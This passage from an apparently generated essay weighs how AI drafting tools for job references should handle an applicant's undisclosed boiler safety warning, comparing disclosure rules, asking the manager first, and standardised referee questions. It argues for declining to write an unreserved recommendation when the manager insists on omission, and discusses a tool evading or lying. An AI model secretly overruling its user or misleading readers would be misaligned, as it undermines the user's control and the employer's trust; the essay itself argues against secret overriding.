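| Rule | What the plant learns about the boiler | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| State whose side the text takes | Nothing, but it knows to ask | Readers may ignore a routine notice |
| Include important unfavourable facts in references and reviews | That Lind skipped a required safety check | Some managers may stop writing references |
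| Link each claim to a record | Nothing | The links could expose private files |
| Have every referee answer the same questions | About the warning, if a question covers it | The form may miss unusual strengths and faults |
| Ask the person served before leaving out an important fact | Whatever the manager decides to disclose | The manager has to make a decision |
| Let the subject see the text and respond | No less than before, and perhaps Lind's explanation | Managers may be less frank |

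A notice about whose interests a text serves works only if it is specific. An employer who reads "Written with AI" still doesn't know who chose the facts. "Mara Lind selected these achievements" makes that clear, and including it in a CV does her very little harm. A similar notice would be a poor excuse in a signed reference, because the employer has asked for the manager's judgement.

Requiring a system to include important unfavourable facts helps the reader most, but somebody has to decide which facts are important. The system could start with formal findings that bear directly on the job, then ask the manager about anything less clear. That would include the boiler warning and probably leave out the client who asked for a different engineer.

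Links to evidence protect against invented claims but not omissions, so a useful draft would also list the important records it left out. The manager could read this list without sending it to the employer.

Some referees in medicine already answer fixed questions. Since the 1990s, emergency departments in the United States have used a standardised letter for students applying to specialist training. It asks the referee to compare each student with others and to report how the department graded its other students, which makes generous grading easier to spot. Referees can still inflate their answers, but if they skip a subject, the gap is visible. The plant could ask every referee, "Has this person received a formal safety warning in the past three years?" An AI system that answered with a paragraph about Lind's licence would obviously be avoiding the question.

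Asking the manager before omitting something important is probably the best starting point, because it takes little time and leaves the choice with him. The system might write: "This draft leaves out the boiler warning, which the plant would probably want to know about. Should it include the warning, cover only her design work, or confirm only her dates of employment?" Liu's benchmark gives some support for asking. A simple program that asked for approval before taking certain steps, and never revealed secrets, succeeded in 92% of negotiations. But it had other advantages, because Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios worked. Asking too many questions would also teach managers to click "yes" without reading.

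Letting Lind see the reference would help her correct mistakes and explain herself. If a faulty alarm had gone off all week, the plant should know that too. But a manager who knows Lind will read it may write more kindly, so she should be able to correct facts and add a response, but not delete criticism she dislikes. This is fairly easy in a performance review, because Lind will normally see the text anyway.

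If the manager insists on leaving the warning out, the system should refuse to write an unreserved recommendation for the boiler room. It can offer a letter that covers only Lind's design work and says so, or one that gives only her job title and dates of employment. Both would give the plant less information than it wants, but they wouldn't imply that Lind is safe around boilers.

### Should users pay for their AI's honesty?

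A candid reference can put Lind at a disadvantage if her rivals' tools flatter them. Her manager might then switch to a tool that asks fewer questions, and the candid tool's developer would lose a customer. One company's good policy won't fix this. Employers can do more by asking every referee the same direct questions, because a system that left the warning out would then have to evade a question or lie.

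Honesty can also help the applicant if employers know which tools are honest. The sceptical reader from the earlier calculation would expect 60% of Lind's file to be favourable after seeing four compliments, while a reader who knew that the tool selected facts fairly would expect 68% after seeing three compliments and one fault. The fault might still lose her a boiler job. For most other jobs, a reference from a tool that employers trust could help her more than unbroken praise from a tool they don't believe.

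People may also object that an AI system should not overrule its user. Lind's manager knows her and the job market, and he may have promised to keep the warning private. Secretly adding the warning to his letter would betray him, and if he was right about the job, it might needlessly ruin her chances. This is a strong argument against inserting facts without permission, but a weaker one for writing anything he asks, since he can still write the letter himself. A limited letter would also let him keep any such promise without vouching for more than he should. For a CV, where readers expect omissions, the system should usually accept the user's choice.

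Unfavourable records can be biased, and an AI system that repeats a biased one would pass a manager's prejudice on to Lind's next employer. A system that mentions a warning should therefore include the warning's date, what the firm found and any response from Lind. It should also treat a formal investigation as better evidence than one manager's note.

Leaving out all criticism wouldn't remove the prejudice, though. A manager who records too many of Lind's faults may also record too few of her achievements. If he writes down ten compliments for a favourite and two for Lind, a system that reports only compliments will still make the favourite look better.
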